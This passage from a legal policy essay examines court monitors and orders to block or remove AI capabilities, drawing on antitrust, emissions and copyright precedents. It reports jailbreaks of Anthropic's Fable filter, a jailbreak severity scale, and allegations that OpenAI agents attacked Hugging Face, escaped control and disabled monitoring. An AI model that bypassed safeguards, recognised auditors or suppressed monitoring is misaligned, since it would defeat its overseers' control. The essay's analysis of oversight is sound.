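Courts were long reluctant to make orders that needed this much attention. In *Ryan v Mutual Tontine* (1893), a London landlord had promised its tenants a porter who would always be on duty, but the porter spent several hours a day working as a chef at a nearby club. The Court of Appeal declined to order the landlord to keep its promise because the court would have had to supervise the porter. The US Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *Marble Company v. Ripley* (1870), a case about a contract to supply marble indefinitely from a Vermont quarry.

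In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), Argyll had closed a loss-making supermarket in Sheffield that its lease required it to keep open. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, refused to order it to keep trading. Lord Hoffmann drew a more useful distinction, between an order to achieve a result and an order to carry on an activity. A court that orders a builder to finish a house can inspect the finished house once. If it orders a shop to keep trading, the parties may come back repeatedly to argue about whether the shop is trading properly, each time under the threat of contempt.

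In practice, an order to remove a capability requires the company to keep running a product without it, because companies keep updating their models and the filters around them. The old doctrine warned against orders to carry on an activity like this. If the company left the model alone after removing the capability, the order would instead be one to achieve a result, and an expert could examine the finished weights and report.

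American judges departed from the doctrine when they began reforming schools and prisons, where no single order would have corrected the violation. In *Ruiz v. Estelle* (1980), Judge William Wayne Justice found conditions in Texas prisons unconstitutional. He appointed a special master, a court officer whose staff could enter the prisons, read records and interview prisoners in private. The court supervised the prisons until 2002.

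Consent decrees made such arrangements easier, because a defendant that has agreed to a monitor can't easily complain about interference. Microsoft, Volkswagen, Uber and Facebook accepted outside scrutiny as part of a settlement or plea, while a court imposed it on Google after a trial.

### Microsoft's Technical Committee

The most developed example in software is the November 2002 final judgment in *United States v. Microsoft*. Courts had found that Microsoft unlawfully protected its Windows monopoly. Among other things, the judgment required Microsoft to let rivals' server software communicate with Windows, and it created a Technical Committee of three software experts to help enforce this. The government plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Nobody who had worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year could serve.

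The committee had a permanent office on Microsoft's campus, at Microsoft's expense. Its members could interview employees, copy documents, inspect equipment and read the company's source code under a confidentiality agreement. They reported to the plaintiffs every six months, and immediately if they suspected a violation. But the judgment barred anyone from using the committee's findings as evidence in court or calling its members as witnesses, so the plaintiffs would have had to prove any violation with other evidence.

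The committee's most useful work was testing the technical documents that Microsoft had to give rivals to explain how to communicate with Windows. Its engineers tried to write working software from the documents and found so many errors and gaps that Microsoft began rewriting them in 2006. The judgment was meant to last five years, but the court extended parts of it until May 2011, mainly because of problems with the documents. A monitor who had only read the documents, or asked managers whether they were complete, would probably have missed many of these problems.

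The precedent is less helpful in one respect, because a monitor has no direct proof that a capability is absent, whereas a working program could prove that the documents were good enough.

Judge Amit Mehta adopted a similar arrangement in his 2025 judgment against Google, after finding that it had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search. The judgment created a technical committee that includes experts in software, artificial intelligence and data security. The committee can examine Google's source code and algorithms but must keep them confidential, and it advises on how Google can safely share search data with competitors. The judgment lasts six years, and Google appealed in January 2026. The committee is too new to have much of a public record, but the judgment shows that an American judge will now order this kind of access without the company's consent.

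### The expert who read Uber's code

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, sued Uber in 2017, alleging that a former Waymo engineer had taken its trade secrets. They settled in February 2018. Uber gave Waymo shares then worth about $245 million and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information in its hardware or software. An independent software expert then reviewed Uber's driving software.

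Uber disclosed in its November 2019 quarterly report that the expert had made adverse findings in August about certain functions of its software. It warned that it might have to redesign the software or pay Waymo for a licence. Uber doesn't appear to have disclosed which functions these were or how it resolved the matter. It agreed to sell its self-driving business a year later.

This is probably the closest precedent to an order about an AI model, because the expert was looking for something the company had learned and had promised not to use. Eighteen months after the settlement, the expert found a problem that no passenger could have noticed. A monitor at an AI company, however, would have to run experiments, including restoration tests, because nobody can read an illustrator's style in a model's weights the way an engineer can read another engineer's code.

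### Volkswagen and the car that recognised a test

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them around California. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit hoping to show that diesel cars could be clean. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times. Yet both passed when California's air regulator tested them in a laboratory. Their software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel to detect a test, and ran the emission controls fully only during one.

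Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars in December 2014 to install new software. The regulator tested them again and found that they still polluted too much on the road. In September 2015, with its 2016 models awaiting approval, the company admitted the deception. In a statement of facts accompanying its guilty plea, it also admitted that employees had described one update as an improvement when they knew it would help the cars recognise tests more accurately.

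An AI company could easily do something similar. If it knows which account belongs to the auditor, it can give that account a stricter filter than everyone else gets. A monitor inside the company can look for such rules and compare the auditor's results with a sample of what ordinary users received.

But Volkswagen's own monitor was appointed after outsiders had exposed the cheating, and had a different job. In April 2017 a federal court put the company on probation for three years and required it to accept an independent monitor for up to that long. The monitor, former US deputy attorney general Larry Thompson, could demand documents and interview staff. His job was to assess whether the company's compliance systems would prevent and detect fraud and environmental offences, and in September 2020 he certified that it had designed and put in place a programme to do this. A separate civil settlement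 required Volkswagen to test some new models on the road with portable equipment, which gives much more direct evidence of whether the cars were clean.

### Facebook's favourable assessments

The FTC's 2012 order against Facebook is the best evidence against relying on outside reviewers. It required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, subject to the FTC's approval.

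PwC's assessment for the two years to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information. Yet Facebook had known since December 2015 about the data that reached Cambridge Analytica.

The assessor's task partly explains the failure. PwC examined whether Facebook was operating the controls it had designed, and relied heavily on what Facebook's managers said. An assessor can do this competently and still not learn where the data went. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter FTC order, which required later assessors to do their own fact-finding, sampling and testing, and not to rely primarily on management's word.

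### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission can get inside access without a court order or a settlement. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API is a connection that lets other software send requests to the model.)

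Article 92's mention of source code reflects an older kind of software. An AI model's capabilities are in its weights, which the article doesn't name. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" ought to cover access to the weights and permission to fine-tune a copy, but a company could dispute this.

After that, Article 93 allows the Commission to require a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

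The underlying duties don't closely match an order to remove a capability. As Marino and colleagues explain, developers of the riskiest models must "mitigate" systemic risks, and an early draft of the accompanying code of practice counted cyberattacks among these. All developers of general-purpose models must also have a policy for complying with copyright law. Unlearning could help developers meet both duties, but a filter might be enough to mitigate a risk. The Commission could therefore inspect the internals of a model that finds software flaws and still accept the company's decision to suppress that ability rather than remove it. The illustrator would have even less to rely on, because the Act requires the company to have a copyright policy but gives her no right to a model that can't draw like her.

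### Florida and California against OpenAI

American states are asking courts to create similar powers case by case. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He also asked the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. In the motion, he argues that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", citing OpenAI's public calls for regulation.

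A court that agreed would still have to define "independent guardrail". It might be a filter supplied by another company, a set of tests that an outsider runs before each new stage of training, or a person with authority to stop the work. As *Argyll* suggests, a vague order would bring the parties back to court constantly. An order that named a monitor and specified what she may inspect would be more workable.

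California sued OpenAI on 16 November over a July incident in which about 700 of the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them while experimenting. If so, someone testing the public version of ChatGPT would learn little about the models involved in the attack. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

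The state wants orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and abate what the state calls a public nuisance. It also seeks the surrender of any resulting profits, restitution, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The penalties could be trivial. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. (It might instead count the people OpenAI allegedly misled, which would produce a far larger sum.) The orders, and the means of checking compliance with them, are therefore likely to matter more than the fines.

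California's account of its investigation is a good argument for appointing a monitor. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, according to Xinhua. The state alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Either way, an investigator who relies on what a company chooses to send will struggle to establish what is missing, while a monitor with access to the test records could count the incidents herself.

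### Evaluators who work at the company

A draft bill in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make inside access routine by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, said that it "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Two rival bills would rely on independent verification organisations instead.

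Testing models before internal use would matter in a case like California's, where the models that caused the trouble had never been on sale. But the SAFE AI Act hasn't passed, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it did.

Other industries have long used resident inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, and it limits how long each can stay at one plant so that they don't become too close to its staff. An evaluator at an AI company would face the same risk, and the company could also tempt her with a much better-paid job.

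A resident evaluator could also help a court enforce a removal order. She would already know the company's systems and could tell the court which models descended from the one at issue. But she would work for the government and focus on catastrophic risks, so she might reasonably have no time to check whether a model can still reproduce song lyrics.

### Who pays and who chooses

A monitor who depends on the company for future work has a reason to be lenient. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the White House has persuaded six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitment is voluntary, each company hires its own auditors, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In September, a coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by the campaign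 group ARI (2026), had already objected that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow. It asked for mandatory, independent audits.

Anthropic has proposed two ways to pay evaluators and auditors. Under a draft federal bill it has circulated, companies could pay their evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). In a letter to California's governor, it suggested that companies pay into a state-run fund, which would pay auditors who work inside the companies, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (2026). OpenAI also supports having auditors work inside companies, but not Anthropic's further proposal that courts be able to block risky models.

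The fund is better than a fixed fee, which removes the incentive to reach a particular result this year but may leave an evaluator hoping that the company will hire her again next year. Facebook's assessor was in that position for most of a decade. With a fund, the company also still pays, as most people would want.

A court can go further by appointing the monitor itself for a single term and dismissing her if she does the job badly. A three-member committee is a reasonable alternative if each side chooses one member, as in the Microsoft case, and those two must agree on the third. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the rival bills, would also have Congress's auditing agency report every year on whether AI auditors as a whole were still independent of the industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

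### Too few qualified people

Most of the people best able to inspect frontier models work for the companies that build them, have worked for them, or want to. Rules against recent employment, like those in the Microsoft and Google judgments, further reduce the already small number of candidates.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that a private assessment industry would have to start from scratch. It suggests that a government body could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to inspect. This seems right for the largest models, because one experienced team could move between the five companies and learn from each. But governments have to recruit from the same pool of experts as private assessors, usually at lower salaries.

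Because of the shortage, a judge who can't follow the technical evidence may also simply adopt the monitor's conclusion, in effect letting the monitor decide the case. The appeals court in the Napster case accepted the judge's use of a technical adviser because the judge had made the decisions herself. A monitor should therefore report her work in enough detail for an expert on the other side to challenge it. The secrecy of the Microsoft committee's work would have prevented such a challenge.

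A permanent monitor is too expensive for most private disputes. A court would probably find that keeping a team of engineers on the company's premises for years was out of proportion to the hypothetical illustrator's loss. A single expert with a defined task, like the one who reviewed Uber's software, would be more realistic. The expert could inspect the model once and return after any major update.

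### Trade secrets

Companies object that a monitor might leak their weights or methods, either deliberately or because her laptop is stolen. This is a serious concern because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards, so an order meant to reduce misuse of a capability could give more people access to it.

The usual answer is a confidentiality agreement, and Microsoft and Google both received one. A monitor who needs the weights can also work on the company's own machines, as an auditor running a restoration test might. The monitor can check the model there against any commitment the company has published.

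Confidentiality also harms everyone else. The public knows that Uber's software failed a review but not why, and another company with the same problem could learn nothing from it. A court could reduce that harm by requiring two reports, a full one for the judge and the experts and a public one that leaves out the secrets but gives the tests and scores.

### Certifying paperwork

Facebook's assessor and Volkswagen's monitor both spent much of their effort on whether the company had suitable policies and procedures. This is understandable, because a monitor can find out within a week whether a company has a written procedure for approving updates, with little risk of being sued over the finding. It is harder to establish whether the updated model can still turn photographs of people into nude images, and a mistake about that would be more embarrassing.

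AI legislation could repeat this. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, in the Office of Representative Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defined an assessment as a review of whether a developer's safety framework, governance policies and similar arrangements were adequate. The bill has since changed, but under that definition an auditor could have given a good mark to a company with excellent policies and a model that still had the forbidden capability.

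Supporters reply that the fault lies in the instructions. The Microsoft committee's experience supports them, since it found the gaps in the documents when its engineers tried to use them. A removal order could likewise require the monitor to choose versions of the product without notice, try to restore the capability within a stated budget, and report every attempt. It could give her direct access to engineers and protect those who speak to her. It should also state what ends her appointment, so that supervision doesn't continue without a clear endpoint, as it did in Texas.

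The monitor should still spend some of her time on policies, because a company without a procedure for checking updates will eventually release a bad one. But policies are evidence about future releases, and the court also needs to know about the model people are using now.

The monitor's sources may be unreliable in a way that had no equivalent at Microsoft. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that AI agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A monitor at such a company could read every log and interview every engineer without learning of a problem, because the engineers might not know about it either. Before the first test began, she would have to insist on records that neither the staff nor the company's AI systems could alter.

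## Does blocking an output count as removing a capability?

A monitor might report that a company's filter blocks every forbidden request but that the model's weights are the same as before the court's order. In that case, the company has suppressed the capability without removing it, and the five views differ on whether that is enough.

People who would test the product count blocking as removal, because they care only whether the forbidden output appears. People who would delete or retrain the model do not. Neither do those who rely on restoration tests, because an auditor with the weights can run the model without the filter and recover the capability without any retraining. Cryptographic proofs and monitors can support either an order to block the output or an order to remove the capability.

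Whether blocking an output counts as removing a capability should depend on the harm. A filter can prevent harm that comes from the output itself, as with the fake nude images in Minnesota. If a government fears that thieves will copy a model and use it to attack banks, a filter on the company's servers would not help. The US government faced a similar choice between blocking and removal in June 2026, over a model that was very good at finding software flaws, and it settled for a filter.

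### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. It explained at the launch that they are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, but its safety classifiers screened for requests about hacking, among other subjects, and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos answered such requests itself, but only a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure could use it.

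Testers had already found weaknesses in the filter. The UK AI Security Institute got single questions past the launch version within a few hours, and some multi-step tasks after about two days, according to SC Media. It did not get the model to complete a long attack. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find faults, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of requests.

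Researchers at Amazon then bypassed the block another way, with prompts that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After their report reached the government, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

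The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was and how the company handled it. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". The think tank CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) gives a similar account, in which the government acted after Anthropic failed to fix the bypass and disable the model immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the flaws that Fable found as minor and already known. It adds that the directive gave no details of the government's concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

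Anthropic then trained a new safety classifier to catch the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the reported technique now fails in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable was back on sale the next day.

The government evidently did not want the capability removed from the weights, because the first model it released lacked the cybersecurity filter. In a letter of 30 June seen by Reuters, the Commerce Secretary wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with officials on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity (The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*). None of those terms requires a change to the weights.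 Anthropic reports that the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, match or exceed Mythos 5 in its cybersecurity tests.

This is only a loose precedent for a removal order, because the directive restricted who could use the models and didn't require Anthropic to remove anything. Still, the regulator could have insisted on a change to the model but instead accepted a better filter for the public and a list of trusted users for the rest.

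### What the public learned about the testing

The government's testers came from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, they tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its own account. Earlier in June, officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised the same reports with two senior officials. Even so, the website of CAISI's parent agency, NIST, lists a later CAISI assessment of at least one Chinese model released in mid-June.

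The public therefore has one sentence about the government's tests, and the company under investigation wrote it. A court could do very little with that. Anthropic did not say how many attempts the 99% figure rests on, or whether the testers reworded the technique. The figure also covers only the technique in the Amazon report. If exactly 1% of attempts succeeded, and each attempt were independent, a user would have an even chance of getting through within 69 tries. (Anthropic says that what gets through may be too vague to help an attacker, and it keeps records of Fable's traffic for 30 days so that it can spot people who keep trying.)

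When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic found in testing that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's safeguards also block the request, the user may get much the same answer from a different model. This fallback is acceptable if the aim is to keep people from using Fable's exceptional skill, but it would not satisfy an order that prohibited the output itself.

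Outsiders can do some checking. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Anthropic now lets anyone report a bypass of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards without signing a confidentiality agreement, and publish it once they and the company have agreed on timing. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, which probably limits how much skilled effort they attract.

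### Weaker models and the severity scale

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 also found the vulnerabilities described in the Amazon report. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had also set the filter to block many requests it considered harmless, as a safety margin, and it says the Amazon technique got only such requests past the filter.

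If those tests are right, they are good evidence that this leak did little damage, but weaker evidence about the filter. An easy flaw that every model can find doesn't show what the same technique would have produced on a harder target. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has not published the tests that would let an outsider confirm this. The Center for AI Safety supports the government's concern by pointing out that Anthropic itself had judged the unfiltered model too dangerous for general release. If people could easily bypass the filter, Fable would carry much of the same risk.

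The defence also works only for some harms. Fable gives no advantage to an attacker who could have used another model to find the same flaw. But when Grok alters a photograph to undress a woman, the harm to her is no smaller if another app would have done the same.

Anthropic has turned this reasoning into a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic proposes scoring each one on four points:

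- Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth: how many different attacks or targets it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone could get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the result if they think it understates the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak rates 0. The Amazon finding would probably rate 0 under that rule if Anthropic's account of it is accurate.

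Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have rated highly, but the same behaviour would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it.

Rating a model against its rivals makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond to a new jailbreak. It would be a poor test of whether a company had obeyed an order, because a company in breach could come into compliance without changing its model, by waiting for competitors to catch up. The rating also depends on which rival models the assessor chooses, and a developer that rates its own product has an interest in that choice.

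CNAS proposes a scale with some of the same elements, which would also measure whether a jailbreak works only for single questions or throughout long tasks the model carries out by itself. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported bypass, try variants, and test it on models from across the industry. This testing would be more useful to a court than the scale, because an independent body would have checked the claim that weaker models can do the same.

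### Critics of the process

In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked the Commerce Department for the evaluations behind the directive and the criteria it would use to lift the controls. No reply seems to be public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* had called for public guidance on the threat and the steps needed to alleviate it.

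Other critics questioned whether the government had the power to act. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export. A customer of Anthropic sued to overturn the directive. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but objects to doing so under rules that outsiders cannot read.

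The request for criteria is the most important of these criticisms for questions of evidence. Anthropic got its models back without anyone publishing what it had to show. Another company in the same position would not know whether 99% was the threshold, a figure that happened to reassure officials, or irrelevant to the decision.

### Do the weights contain the song?

Copyright law can give a court a reason to reject blocking even if the filter never fails. If a model's weights contain a copy of a song's lyrics, keeping the weights may be unlawful even if no one ever sees them. Courts in Munich and London considered this question within a week of each other in November 2025 and reached different conclusions.

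GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. It argued that ChatGPT recited large parts of them word for word in response to simple requests. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court largely agreed with GEMA. According to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (2025), the court found that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that holding them in this form was already a reproduction under copyright law. Reciting them to a user was a further infringement, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025).

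The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court granted GEMA an injunction, damages and a right to information from OpenAI. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* says OpenAI must stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in September 2026. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" by applying it to something that happens incidentally in training. If the appeal judges agree, OpenAI could go back to relying on filters.

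A week earlier, the English High Court had rejected Getty Images' copyright claim against Stability AI over its model Stable Diffusion. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training itself, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. As the law firm Slaughter and May explains, Getty argued that the statute doesn't require an infringing copy to contain a copy. It did not claim that the model contained its photographs. The judge held that the statute does require an infringing copy to contain a copy, and found that Stable Diffusion stores none.

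She gave Getty permission to appeal, saying the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software generally, according to Tobitt (2025). Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* listed the appeal as pending in May 2026.

The two judgments are largely compatible, though people often present them as opposites. The Munich court had evidence that a text model reproduced particular songs, and it concluded that the model contained them. In the London case, nobody argued that the model contained the photographs. A judge could accept both decisions and ask, for each work, whether the weights contain it.

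Each possible answer would require different proof:

- If the law objects only to outputs, as the English decision implies for a model that stores no copies, the company has to show that its filter works. Tests of the product are the right evidence, and the weights can stay as they are.
- If the law objects to stored copies, as in Munich, a filter does not cure the infringement and also hides the evidence of it. GEMA could prove its case because ChatGPT recited the lyrics. Had a filter stopped that, GEMA would have needed to run the model without the filter or carry out a restoration test.
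- If Getty wins its appeal, the question will be how the developer made the model. Unlearning might then be no better than a filter, because it would not change the model's history. The developer would need training records showing that it had made a new model without the photographs.

A claimant could win the argument about stored copies and still end up with only a filter, depending on where the weights are kept. The Munich order concerns infrastructure in Germany, so OpenAI could perhaps comply by keeping the weights elsewhere and filtering what German users see. Even if Getty wins, Stability might escape liability for the web version of its model because those weights are on servers abroad, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). Only the downloadable version brings the weights into the UK.

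### When a filter is enough

The best reason to accept blocking is that it is fast. Fable went back on sale 19 days after the directive, with a filter made for the purpose. Retraining a model of that size would probably take months, and in the meantime the public would either go without the model or keep using the unfiltered version.

A company can also undo a filter, which matters for provisional rulings like the one against Grok and for any order that a higher court might overturn. If a court orders a company to erase its weights and later loses confidence in the decision, the court can't restore them.

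Blocking also lets some people keep a capability that others should not have. The skill that makes Fable dangerous helps Mythos's users find and fix flaws in their own software. Removing it from the weights would have taken it from both groups, unless Anthropic maintained two separate models. The government may also have wanted to keep it, since the Financial Times reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks, according to the Center for AI Safety. Courts and litigants have accepted filters in copyright cases too. A court ordered Napster to block the listed songs as far as feasible, and in *Concord v. Anthropic*, an American suit over song lyrics, the parties agreed on guardrails.

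The strongest reason not to count blocking as removal is that anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the filters. Someone who stole Fable's weights would in effect have Mythos, without its restriction to approved customers. Blocking should therefore not count as compliance if the model's weights are already public or the company plans to release them.

A filter also blocks a capability only while it is on. Anthropic runs the same weights with the cybersecurity filter off for some customers, so an error in one account's permissions could give an ordinary user the full capability. Anthropic also adjusts its filters. The new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did, and the company wants to reduce these false alarms, which it can do without changing the model. The filter that CAISI tested in June may not be the one in use by December. Inside a company,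 staff and AI agents may work without a filter, as California alleges happened at OpenAI.

Blocking can still be enough if the harm comes from the public product and the weights are well protected. But outsiders cannot fully verify it, because although anyone with an account can test whether Fable refuses a request, only someone with access to Anthropic's systems can find out who holds copies of the weights, how well the company guards them, and which accounts bypass the filter. A company that relies on blocking should have to prove those things as well. The court should also write "block" in its order if that is what it means, because a company that swore it had "removed" the capability from Fable 5 would have sworn falsely.

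## Can an order define a capability or a style precisely enough to test?

An order has to define the capability or style at issue, as well as say whether the company must block it or remove it. Suppose a judge tells a company to remove the hypothetical illustrator's style from its image model, but doesn't define that style. Her expert looks at 500 pictures from the altered model and recognises her slanting rooftops and ochre shadows, while the company's expert sees ordinary watercolour. They agree about what the model draws but not about what the order forbids, so testing another 5,000 pictures won't help.

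### Orders too vague to enforce

Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, requires every injunction issued by an American federal court to state its terms specifically and to describe "in reasonable detail" what it forbids or requires. The order itself must contain that description, and can't simply refer to the complaint or another document.

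Appeals courts do enforce the rule. After a Texas university cut several sports teams, a trial judge ordered it to "preserve" its women's teams while the athletes' lawsuit continued. One of those teams, the bowling team, had stopped existing months earlier. The order didn't say whether the university had to hire a coach, by when, or how many competitions it had to enter, so the Fifth Circuit vacated the order in *Myers v. Stephen F. Austin State University* (2025). An order to "remove" a capability or style from an AI model would raise at least as many questions.

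The most useful case for AI is *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018). LabMD was a cancer-testing laboratory, and a file-sharing program on its billing manager's computer exposed the personal information of 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information, but an appeals court threw the order out.

Judge Gerald Tjoflat explained why the FTC's order against LabMD was unenforceable by imagining an attempt to enforce it. The FTC complains that LabMD's programme lacks some measure, x, and calls an expert who says that a reasonable programme needs x. LabMD calls an equally qualified expert who disagrees. The judge can't determine from the order which expert is right, so the FTC can't prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, the standard for civil contempt. If the judge orders x anyway, she has rewritten the order,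 and the FTC may soon return to ask for y. Tjoflat thought that a narrow order, requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs, might have been easy to enforce.

An order to take "reasonable measures" against imitating an illustrator would have the same defect as the FTC's order. Each side would bring an expert on what is reasonable, and a restoration test or a monitor's report wouldn't settle the dispute, because the order would give no standard for judging the results.

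### Song lyrics in *Concord v. Anthropic*

The dispute between music publishers and Anthropic shows that an order can be too vague even when it covers song lyrics, which should be an easy case because anyone can compare an output with the words of a song.

Concord, Universal Music, ABKCO and related companies sued Anthropic in October 2023, alleging that it had trained Claude on their lyrics and that Claude reproduced them. The companies identified 500 songs and asked for a preliminary injunction covering both Claude's outputs and Anthropic's future training.

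The two sides settled the part of the dispute about outputs. Under Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which the judge signed on 2 January 2025, Anthropic must maintain the guardrails it already had and apply consistent ones to new models and products. It may change them if this does not "materially diminish" their efficacy. If the publishers find lyrics getting past the guardrails, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and either explain in writing how and when it will fix the problem or state clearly that it won't. The publishers can then ask the judge to enforce the agreement.

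The agreement doesn't describe the guardrails, set an acceptable failure rate or record how well they worked when the judge signed it. If the publishers later found that 3% of their requests produced lyrics, they would struggle to show that the guardrails had got worse, because they would have no January figure to compare. The complaint procedure partly makes up for this by letting the publishers raise a particular song and output, which the parties can then argue about. That is a sensible way to deal with individual leaks, but it gives the judge no way to decide whether the guardrails as a whole still comply.

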